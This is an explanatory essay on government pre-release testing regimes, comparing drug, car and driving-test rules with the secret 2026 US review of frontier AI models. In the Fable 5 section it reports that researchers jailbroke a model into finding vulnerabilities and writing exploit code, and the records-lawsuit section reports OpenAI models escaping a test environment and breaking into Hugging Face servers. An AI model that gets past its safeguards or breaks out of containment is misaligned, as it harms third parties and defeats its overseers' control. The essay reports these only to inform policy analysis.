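# Designing government tests that powerful technologies must pass before release

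## What pre-release testing is and what its designers must decide

A pre-release testing regime is a set of rules for testing whether a product is dangerous before anyone may sell, deploy or publish it. Medicines and aircraft have had such regimes for decades. Cars have a looser one, in which manufacturers vouch for their own products. In 2026 the United States began to test frontier models under an unpublished framework. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time.

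### A drug, a car and an AI model

Frances Kelsey was new to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when she was assigned an application to sell Kevadon, a sedative better known as thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Kelsey found the company's data incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite mounting pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects, including shortened and missing limbs, in thousands of European children. Clarke, in *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article, also describes the law Kelsey worked under, which is more instructive for test designers. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing its papers unless the FDA objected, so an inattentive reviewer would have let thalidomide through. Congress reversed this rule in 1962. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may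 now put a new drug into interstate commerce until an FDA approval is in effect, and the applicant must submit full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and whether it works.

No official tests the brakes of a new American car before it goes on sale. The requirements are published in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*). The manufacturer must determine, with due care, that its car meets them, and then certify that it does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained in a letter that it checks afterwards by testing vehicles already on sale (NHTSA, *Interpretation File Search*). In another letter, NHTSA wrote that it "does not provide approvals" of motor vehicles. According to a notice from NHTSA (2020), the published test procedures govern the agency's own checks, and a manufacturer need not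 design a car so that those procedures will work on it.

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 while warning that it was skilled at breaking computer security (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had submitted Astra for federal review. The review stems from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in which President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took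 part, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

### The forms a regime can take

The drug, the car and the AI model each came under a different type of regime. Two other types are common enough to name.

| Form | What happens before release | If the regulator stays silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The regulator must say yes; release without that is unlawful | The product stays off the market | New drugs in the US since 1962 |
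| Type approval | An authority tests and approves a design; the maker may then sell copies of it | The design stays off the market | Aircraft |
| Notification with a waiting period | The maker files its papers and waits a fixed time | The maker may release | New drugs in the US before 1962 |
| Self-certification | The maker declares that the product meets a public standard; the regulator checks after release | Nothing changes, since nobody is waiting for an answer | Cars in the US |
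| Voluntary testing | The maker chooses whether to submit the product | The maker may release | Frontier AI models in the US since 2026 |

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier AI models much as governments approve aircraft, describes type approval in American aviation. The manufacturer brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, and they devise tests for prototypes together. The prototypes then undergo load-bearing and extreme-conditions tests on the ground and fly in a wide range of conditions. If the results satisfy the regulator, the manufacturer may produce and sell aircraft of that design.

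The default rule determines whether a product can be released if the regulator has not decided by its deadline. It therefore also determines who bears the consequences of a slow or overworked office, which is the maker under pre-market approval and the public under a waiting period.

Self-certification is the form least compatible with a secret standard, since a manufacturer can hardly certify that it meets a standard it has not read. The other forms can use a secret standard, at least in principle. The names of these forms describe their legal status, which may differ from how they work in practice. For example, De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that AI developers probably go along with the voluntary US review because resisting would be worse for them than complying.

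### What "publish the criteria" can mean

People who ask a government to publish its criteria may want any of five things. The practical driving test in Great Britain is a simple example that includes all five, and the agency that runs it treats them differently.

The standard is what must be true of a product (here, a learner) for it to pass. The government's page *Driving test faults and your result* sets it out as three grades of fault. A dangerous fault involves actual danger to someone or property, a serious fault is potentially dangerous, and a driving fault is neither, though it can become serious if repeated. The threshold is the measured level that separates a pass from a fail. A learner passes with no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The standard and threshold together make up the test criteria, and both are public for the driving test.

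The test method is the procedure for measuring the learner against the standard, and it is also public in some detail. Before the test changed in December 2017, the agency published the examiners' marking sheet, their guidance and videos of the new manoeuvres, and named the model of sat nav that examiners would use (Despatch, *Driving test changes*, 2017).

Test items are the particular questions, tasks, routes or attacks in one run of a test. For a learner driver, the main item is the route. Test centres used to put their routes online. The agency stopped this in October 2010, and the minister responsible said that learning routes by rote did not teach people to drive safely, according to the BBC's *Driving test routes no longer available online*. When instructors asked for the new sat nav routes in 2017, the agency refused for the same reason. It does publish the chance of being asked to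 do an emergency stop, which is one in three.

Learner drivers get their results privately, first from the examiner and then by email. The public gets overall figures, such as the 48% of tests that learners failed in June 2026. Ready to Pass' *Driving test marking, faults and results* also lists the ten most common reasons for failing.

So "publish the criteria" could mean asking what counts as bad driving, how much of it the examiner will tolerate, how the examiner will mark it, which roads the test will use, or how many people fail. Only the roads would ruin the test if published, and the agency has published the other four.

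People arguing over AI testing mix up the same five things. Some governments publish the threshold at which a model comes under their rules. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives it as 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations used to train the model) in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Trump's order also uses a threshold to determine which models the framework covers, but that threshold is classified. The order sets no pass mark for the models it covers.

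Critics of the framework want different parts of it made public. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that he sees none for hiding how the programme works (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). De Mooy wants the threshold published. She points out that US export controls have for decades used published limits, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

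### What openness is for

When the standard is public, a company can design to it and estimate in advance whether it will pass. Drug law also protects companies from changes to the test. Once the FDA and an applicant have agreed in writing on a trial's design, the agency cannot change the terms after testing begins unless the applicant consents or a substantial scientific issue has come up. Under the AI framework, how much warning a company gets seems to depend on its size. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that a handful of large companies will learn the standards while their competitors guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

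Outsiders can also correct a bad test if they can see it. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and more than 100 people died before the FDA had retrieved the stock. *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody had tested the elixir for toxicity until a laboratory of the American Medical Association did so after the first deaths. Almost any chemist who had seen the company's list of tests would have noticed the gap. Outsiders can catch smaller problems in the same way. A reader commenting on the driving agency's 2017 post pointed out that the learner in the official video seemed to reverse using only the mirrors, and asked whether examiners would now accept that.

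The other two purposes concern the regulator's own conduct. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that if nobody can see the criteria, nobody can rule out that officials cleared one company because of its political standing or held another back for equally bad reasons. He also thinks the whole point of a government evaluation is to give the public confidence by providing a second opinion on the developer's safety claims, and that a second opinion nobody can examine provides very little confidence. This is persuasive, but public confidence is worth having only if the test is good, and a well-publicized bad test could also produce a lot of it.

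### What secrecy is for

Secrecy prevents gaming, which means improving the test result without improving what the test is meant to measure. The British government stopped publishing its driving test routes and, in January 2012, its theory test questions. It explained in *Better testing for better drivers* that it withheld the questions so that candidates would study the subject instead of memorising answers. This argument justifies keeping test items secret, but very little else. It also weakens each time an examiner reuses an item. One reader of the 2017 post predicted that instructors would record the routes by leaving their own sat navs running during tests.

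Test items for AI models can take months to replace. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute could publish that result without releasing the network for anyone to practise on.

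A second reason for secrecy is to keep dangerous knowledge and intelligence sources from adversaries. A collection of working attacks is useful to attackers. If an intelligence agency builds the benchmark, the choice of tasks may also reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about. The National Security Agency has a leading part in the American benchmark. Londoño concedes that published attacks could help attackers and wants specific restrictions to prevent this, but wants the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria to be public.

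The third reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. A drug application contains the drug's full composition and describes how the company makes it. Trump's order provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection when developers hand over their models. Because these secrets belong to the company, protecting them is a reason to withhold what it submitted and some of the results, but not the government's own standard.

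### A claim to test

In August 2026, after the White House had declined to publish the framework, a Semafor columnist wrote that drug approval methods and car safety tests are not secret because a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence that the government can evaluate the product and keep people safe. The column also contains a reason for keeping AI tests private. The columnist argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That knowledge could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it to itself.

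The comparison is a factual claim that may hold for some parts of a test and not for others. It holds for the American brake standard, which anyone can read. The case of drugs is less clear. The rule that a drug must be safe and effective is public, but a company can meet the FDA to agree on the trials that will form the main basis of its claim to effectiveness, and the law entitles the company to minutes of that meeting on request. The regulator and a single applicant can thus work out the specific test between them. Whether that counts as a secret method depends on how much of it other people see, and when.

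The columnist's reason for privacy also raises the question of what the AI review is for. If it is mainly a briefing for the government, products don't pass or fail it, and the way governments treat drugs and cars has little bearing on it. But if the review affects who may release a model and when, the comparison applies in full, and wanting to keep the findings private does not obviously justify keeping the threshold private.

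### The designer's decisions, in order

Someone designing a regime has five decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. What form should the regime take, and on what legal basis? A regulator needs legal power to forbid a release, and in his order Trump expressly declined to authorise any mandatory licence for AI models.
2. Which of the five parts should the government publish, which should it show only to the makers, and which should it keep to itself?
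3. How should the government make the criteria? The usual American procedure is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. It can be slow: the rule that created the car brake standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995), was the eighth notice in a docket that dated from 1985.
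4. Who runs the test, with what access to the product and for how long? The default rule belongs here, and so does a way of putting errors right.
5. What reasons must the government give, and to whom does it answer? Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an agency acted within its powers, by the required procedure and with adequate reasons. A British learner has something similar on a small scale, since a court will hear an appeal only on the ground that the examiner did not follow the law, and the most the learner can win is a refund or a free retest. An AI developer has less to go on, because Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

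## The United States review of frontier AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026 the US government tested frontier models by private agreement with two companies. By early August, without any new law from Congress, it had forced one company to withdraw two models, persuaded another to delay a public launch, and finished a framework for reviewing future models, which it would not publish.

### Testing by agreement

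The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, began the testing. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, MeriTalk reported. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

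By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also states that developers frequently provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary release version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version would show how well the model refuses but little about what it can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

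NIST presented this work as a way to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements". It mentioned no pass mark and no power to hold back a model. It didn't name the models CAISI had evaluated or describe the findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers. The lack of transparency is tolerable for an advisory service, since a company will probably speak more freely to a tester who keeps findings confidential, but it is harder to defend once the test affects whether a product can be sold.

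### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409 to that announcement. According to CBS News, Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed the order on June 2.

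The order gave agencies 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. Officials were to use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

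The other was the voluntary framework, which the order does not classify. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", who get early access that is meant to help them secure critical infrastructure such as power and banking systems. The government's own 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

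The order does not determine what happens if the testers find something alarming. Because it disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no enforceable rights, it gave the government no new power to forbid a release and gave companies no right to a prompt answer or to the same treatment as their competitors.

The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order relied on existing funding and did not make clear which agency would do technical work such as building the benchmark. The Service also pointed out that a government creates a target for thieves when it collects sensitive details of many companies' models.

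### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

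At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed in court by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for records of the review. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody. The directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

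The danger turned out to concern a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable in a way that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

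The government has said little about its side of the story. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were a last resort, used only after officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Outsiders cannot check this account, but if it is right, the dispute was at least partly about how Anthropic behaved that day, and not only about how severe the jailbreak was.

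Anthropic complained that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard applied to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. One can discount this as a company defending its product and still accept the underlying point, which is that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

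- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could get hold of it.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. The scale is a first attempt at a public standard, but the version Anthropic has described has no threshold for government action.

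On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It did not publish their names or say how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, even though another office of the same department had ordered the shutdown because of a way around the old ones.

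The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the conditions that Anthropic look for security risks, coordinate with the government over the release of future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these commitments in a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The Atlantic Council observes that the bureau often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but negotiated this settlement in private and left the next company with no guidance. It also doubts that export controls, which usually target particular uses of AI such as weapons development, were the right tool.

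Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for that power to rest on a statute and a transparent process. The company and its critics in government may therefore have disagreed less about the principle than the nineteen-day shutdown suggested.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, with Fable still unavailable, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of launching them openly as planned. Altman called the change "bad news" and said that OpenAI had made it at the government's request. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company also said that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, but thought it was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

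Companies sometimes limit a first release, as Anthropic chose to do for Mythos. The government's role in OpenAI's release was new, because it asked for the limits and appears to have decided when they ended. It issued no order that OpenAI could have challenged, and it did not explain publicly what had worried officials or what had reassured them twelve days later.

### The August framework

On August 3 the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies, while companies without an invitation learned nothing. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those invited, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*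 reported that Nvidia staff also took part. Officials nevertheless told the invited companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month, Semafor reported.

People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. According to *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run, after their release. It therefore offers little protection against strong Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Daily Signal reported that the administration later considered extending the framework to open models.

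The leaked definition does not quite match the order. The order covers a model if its cyber capabilities pass a measured threshold, whereas the "national security risks" in the leaked definition could include much more than cyber. Perhaps the framework describes covered models loosely and the classified threshold determines which ones qualify. Either way, a developer outside the briefings cannot tell from public documents whether its next model is covered and would have to ask. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that such firms may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining. Because the regime is voluntary, secrecy would then leave their models untested.

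Foreign governments have a similar problem. Axios could not establish in August whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and British officials did not answer its questions. In September, Politico reported that the administration had asked companies to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute until American tests were done. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so the request would make an existing second examiner wait for the first. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

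### What outsiders can see

For the British driving test, the public can see everything except the routes and individual results. Much less is visible here.

| Part of the test | What the public can see | What companies in the review can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Whatever the framework contains on the point |
| Threshold | Nothing official; leaks describe covered models in general terms | Government assessments, "as appropriate" |
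| Test method | An outline: up to 30 days' access, a classified cyber benchmark, and often a model with reduced safeguards | More, since some companies' staff work with the evaluators |
| Test items | Nothing | Unknown |
| Results | CAISI's count of its evaluations, and whatever a company chooses to repeat | Probably at least part of their own |

The government may not have published a standard because nobody has written one, and a review that only briefed the government would not need one. But officials decided that Fable should go offline, that it could return, and that GPT-5.6 could go on general release, so they must have had some basis for deciding. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the result "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico, which PYMNTS repeated. Khan blamed a lack of preparation, saying the Trump administration had dismissed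 the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed.

The public learns the results mainly from the companies, which would have little reason to publicize a bad report. CAISI's good opinion of Fable's safeguards, for example, is known because Anthropic repeated it.

### The argument over secrecy

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because it has to contain working attacks. Confidentiality also makes it easier for developers to hand over unreleased models, which are among their most valuable assets. Flexibility has some value too in a field that moves this fast. NIST stressed that it had drafted CAISI's agreements to let the government respond rapidly to new advances, and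 a published rule is usually slower to change than a private understanding.

Several critics accept much of this. De Mooy agrees that security review before release is reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that has harshly criticized the framework, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

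These reasons mostly concern the benchmark and the companies' own secrets, but the framework is a separate document. A White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said, without giving a reason, that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Officials could presumably publish how a company applies, how long it waits and how they choose trusted partners without revealing any attacks.

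How much this matters depends on whether the review is voluntary. If it is, a company can refuse terms it dislikes, and outsiders have a weaker claim to read them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune that the government could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Others think the review is not voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order created a de facto system of involuntary preapproval, and took the Fable shutdown and the GPT-5.6 launch as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. The Center for American Progress reads the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

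The threat is plausible, but the facts only partly fit it. Anthropic had taken part in government testing by giving officials access before the launch, and it lost its models anyway. A rival would learn from this that taking part offers little protection, and that refusing a government request is unwise once something has gone wrong. OpenAI agreed to such a request two weeks later. The pressure is real, but it comes from the government's willingness to use other powers and has little to do with the framework, which did not yet exist.

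The objection about favouritism does not depend on settling this. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the example works because no outsider could find out if it did. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that wrote to the White House asking for the framework, made a narrower demand that would require no technical disclosure. Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules for AI, objected that a rulebook meant to keep companies from endangering the public cannot work if only the companies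 know what is in it.

### The records lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The first item in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) was the framework's complete text. The group also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and what legal authority the government relied on. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had set up in July under the same order.

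The request did not include the classified benchmark or the threshold, which the government has the strongest reasons to withhold. This makes the case a fairly clean test of how far those reasons extend to other material.

Protect Democracy wanted an answer quickly because new models come out every few weeks or months, so a framework released at the usual pace, it argued, would describe decisions already made. It also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy complained that the people now working on fixes could not tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. The order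 gives some ground for concern, since its benchmark measures how capable a model is at cyber operations rather than its tendency to break out of a test.

The National Cyber Director's office answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The science office asked to receive the request by another route. The Treasury and the export bureau did not reply in time to the request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. According to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also moved for a preliminary injunction, an order that would take effect before the court decided the case. It wanted the records by September 30, with an index giving the legal ground for withholding each item.

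The government replied on October 30 and withheld every record it found. If the framework is unclassified, as the White House official said in August, the act's exemption for classified material cannot cover it. The government would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information or privileged internal deliberations. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

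## Choosing the form of the regime and its legal basis

Congress chose pre-market approval for new drugs in 1962 and wrote it into law. In 2026, a voluntary framework and an export-control letter became the regime for AI models without anyone making a comparable choice. A designer with more time would start with the hazard, choose the form of regime that suits it, and then check whether anyone has the legal power to impose it.

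### Matching the form to the hazard

The form that suits a product depends mostly on the four questions in the table. The answers for type approval are the same as for pre-market approval, except that one decision covers every copy of a design.

| Question | Pre-market approval | Notification with a waiting period | Self-certification | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the harm after release? | Worth its cost where nobody can | Works if the regulator can spot trouble in time | Relies on recalls | Relies on the maker's willingness to withdraw the product |
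| Does a valid test exist? | Needs one, or the regulator is guessing | Can manage with a rough one | Needs one that is public and repeatable | Can help to develop one |
| How many products arrive? | Few | More, since the regulator acts only on the worrying ones | Any number | As many as makers volunteer |
| Who holds the information? | The maker, who must hand it over in order to sell | The maker, who files it and leaves the regulator to find the faults | The maker, though the regulator can buy the product and check | The maker, who shares what it likes |

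For AI, the answer to the first question depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable. This prevents the next attack, though it doesn't undo past ones. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people can keep copies that nobody can recall. The case for strict rules before release is therefore stronger for open models, yet the leaked 2026 framework covers only closed ones.

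A test held just before release comes too late to prevent earlier theft of the model's weights. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief can copy the weights before release and gain as much as if he had trained the model himself.

There is a valid test for whether a car stops within a given distance. There are also useful tests of particular skills in AI models, such as breaking into a simulated network, but there is no agreed way to decide from the scores whether a model is safe.

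The number of products is hard to judge. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a regulator would have few applicants. It could still have many applications, because developers often release models and keep altering the ones already on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what would count as a new model when a developer can make one by adjusting or combining old ones. Requiring approval for every small change would overwhelm the regulator, but if all changes were exempt, a developer could get a weaker version approved and strengthen it afterwards.

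A car regulator can buy a car and test its brakes, but an AI regulator that buys access to a model gets only the version with its safeguards on. This would be a serious weakness of self-certification for AI even if there were a good public standard.

### The case for approving frontier models, and the objections

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI", but the administration later retreated from the idea, according to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. *Certified Safe* had already described how such a regime might work. A developer planning to train a very large model would first apply for permission, describing the model, estimating how its abilities would grow and showing that its security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the developer would plan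 experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, if the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy the model.

*Certified Safe* argues that these stages already match how companies build models, so the regulator could add checkpoints without changing the work much. Developers would also have a reason to reveal what they know about a model's dangers, since they could not sell it otherwise. The regulator would keep the power to order a recall, because new behaviour can surface long after launch.

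The main difficulty is the state of the tests. *Certified Safe* lists, among the obstacles to its own plan, writing requirements that would guarantee a model is ready and devising experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Those two tasks make up most of a test. The policy analyst Dean Ball, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in June 2026, complained that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The standard also cannot be that nobody can defeat the safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that no security system is perfect and that a regime demanding perfection might leave no useful frontier models.

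Delay also costs money. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that a frontier model has only a few months on the market before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of waiting reduces the time a developer has to recover its costs. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug, and a review that long would make many models obsolete before launch. This seems to me a good argument for a short review with a firm deadline, but a weak one against having a review at all.

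Critics also fear that requiring approval would entrench the largest firms, which can best afford the paperwork. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that damages start-ups. How much an approval requirement would favor the largest firms depends on which companies have to apply. A regime that covered only companies spending at least a billion dollars a year on AI would hardly affect start-ups, though it might burden a mid-sized competitor about to reach that threshold.

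The James Madison Institute objects to approval on political grounds, arguing that a choke point built with good intentions will become a tool of power for whichever administration inherits it. This danger is real, but it is worse under informal control. Out of Control opposes an FDA for AI but called the Fable directive even worse, comparing it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. A reader replied that a real FDA mostly provides a slow but clear route to approval, whereas Anthropic had faced a recall power with no published standard behind it.

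Voluntary testing avoids most of these drawbacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed that developers let CAISI try out models with new capabilities while another agency helped others to prepare their defences, all under existing law. However, a reckless developer can decline to take part. For models that a company can switch off, a law could require the developer to notify the regulator and wait a short period, during which the regulator could object. That would bind reckless developers too, without requiring the regulator to certify anything as safe. The case for full approval is strongest where a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with a demonstrated dangerous skill, because published weights cannot be recalled.

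### What brings a model under the rules

Drug law covers every new drug, but an AI regime needs a rule for picking out the few models worth examining. Legislators have mostly based that rule on the computing power used in training. A developer can count the training operations before anyone has tested the model, and the count roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

Training compute became a less accurate guide to a model's capabilities in 2024. That year California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Soon after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen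 outside the bill. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task, even though each is below the threshold.

How to count the computing used to train a model is also disputable. Developers restart failed training runs and train models on text generated by other models, so a rule must specify whether to count the computing used in the failed runs and in generating the text. Each way of counting gives a company near the threshold a way to stay under it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models.

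One American rule tried to deal with that last problem. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any less powerful than the best model with published weights. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, but the rule still measured power by counting operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

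Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about, and Trump's order uses it as a trigger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark of this kind the scaffolding that a mandatory regime would need. But somebody must test a model to learn whether the testing rules apply to it, so a developer that wants to avoid the rules has a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse, since the public relies on developers to investigate their own models. A capability trigger also misses whatever its benchmark doesn't measure. For example, a cyber threshold could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but expert in biology.

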